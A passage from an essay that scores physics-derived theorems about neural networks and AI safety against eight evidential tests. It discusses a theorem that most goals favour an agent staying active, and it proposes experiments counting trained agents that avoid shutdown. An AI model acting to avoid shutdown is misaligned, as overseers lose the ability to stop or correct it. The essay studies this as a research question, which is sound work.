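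Physicists' methods have produced tested results about neural networks when the terms had definite meanings. In 2016 Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues used mean-field theory, which physicists developed for magnets, to study how signals pass through a network before training. In an "ordered" phase, the difference between two similar inputs shrinks from layer to layer, and in a "chaotic" phase it grows. If it shrinks by 10% per layer, only 0.5% of it remains after 50 layers, which leaves little for training to use. The theory used the spread of a network's random starting parameters to predict how deep the network could be and still learn, and the results of image-recognition experiments matched the predictions. In 2018 Lechao Xiao and colleagues used the theory to train a network with 10,000 layers. Here the concept of a phase gives engineers a usable prediction about whether a network can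 learn, but not about whether what it learns is safe.

### How the claims score

The table applies the eight tests to the four theorems and the tipping formula.

| Test | Capable agents contain world models | Most goals favour staying active | Safe networks have zero volume | No fast check works for every system | Tipping formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Measurement | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | Partly |
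| 2. Chance | – | – | – | – | Partly |
| 3. New data | Partly | Untested | No | – | Partly |
| 4. Sensitivity | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| 5. Control | Untested | Untested | No | – | Partly |
| 6. Mechanism | Yes | Partly | No | – | Yes |
| 7. Premises | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | – |
| 8. Precision | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |

The theorem about world models is the most successful because it connects a testable ability to information the agent must have, and bounds the error. The theorem about staying active needs an account of how training produces goals. Researchers could begin to supply one by training many copies of a small agent from different random starting points and counting how many avoid shutdown in situations they never met in training. Repeating the count with one shutdown state and with ten would show whether Thorstad's objection matters for trained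 agents as well as in theory.

The failure of Yao's impossibility proof is not evidence that making AI safe is easy. A developer who rejects the proof still has to show that training has the right target and gets close enough to it.
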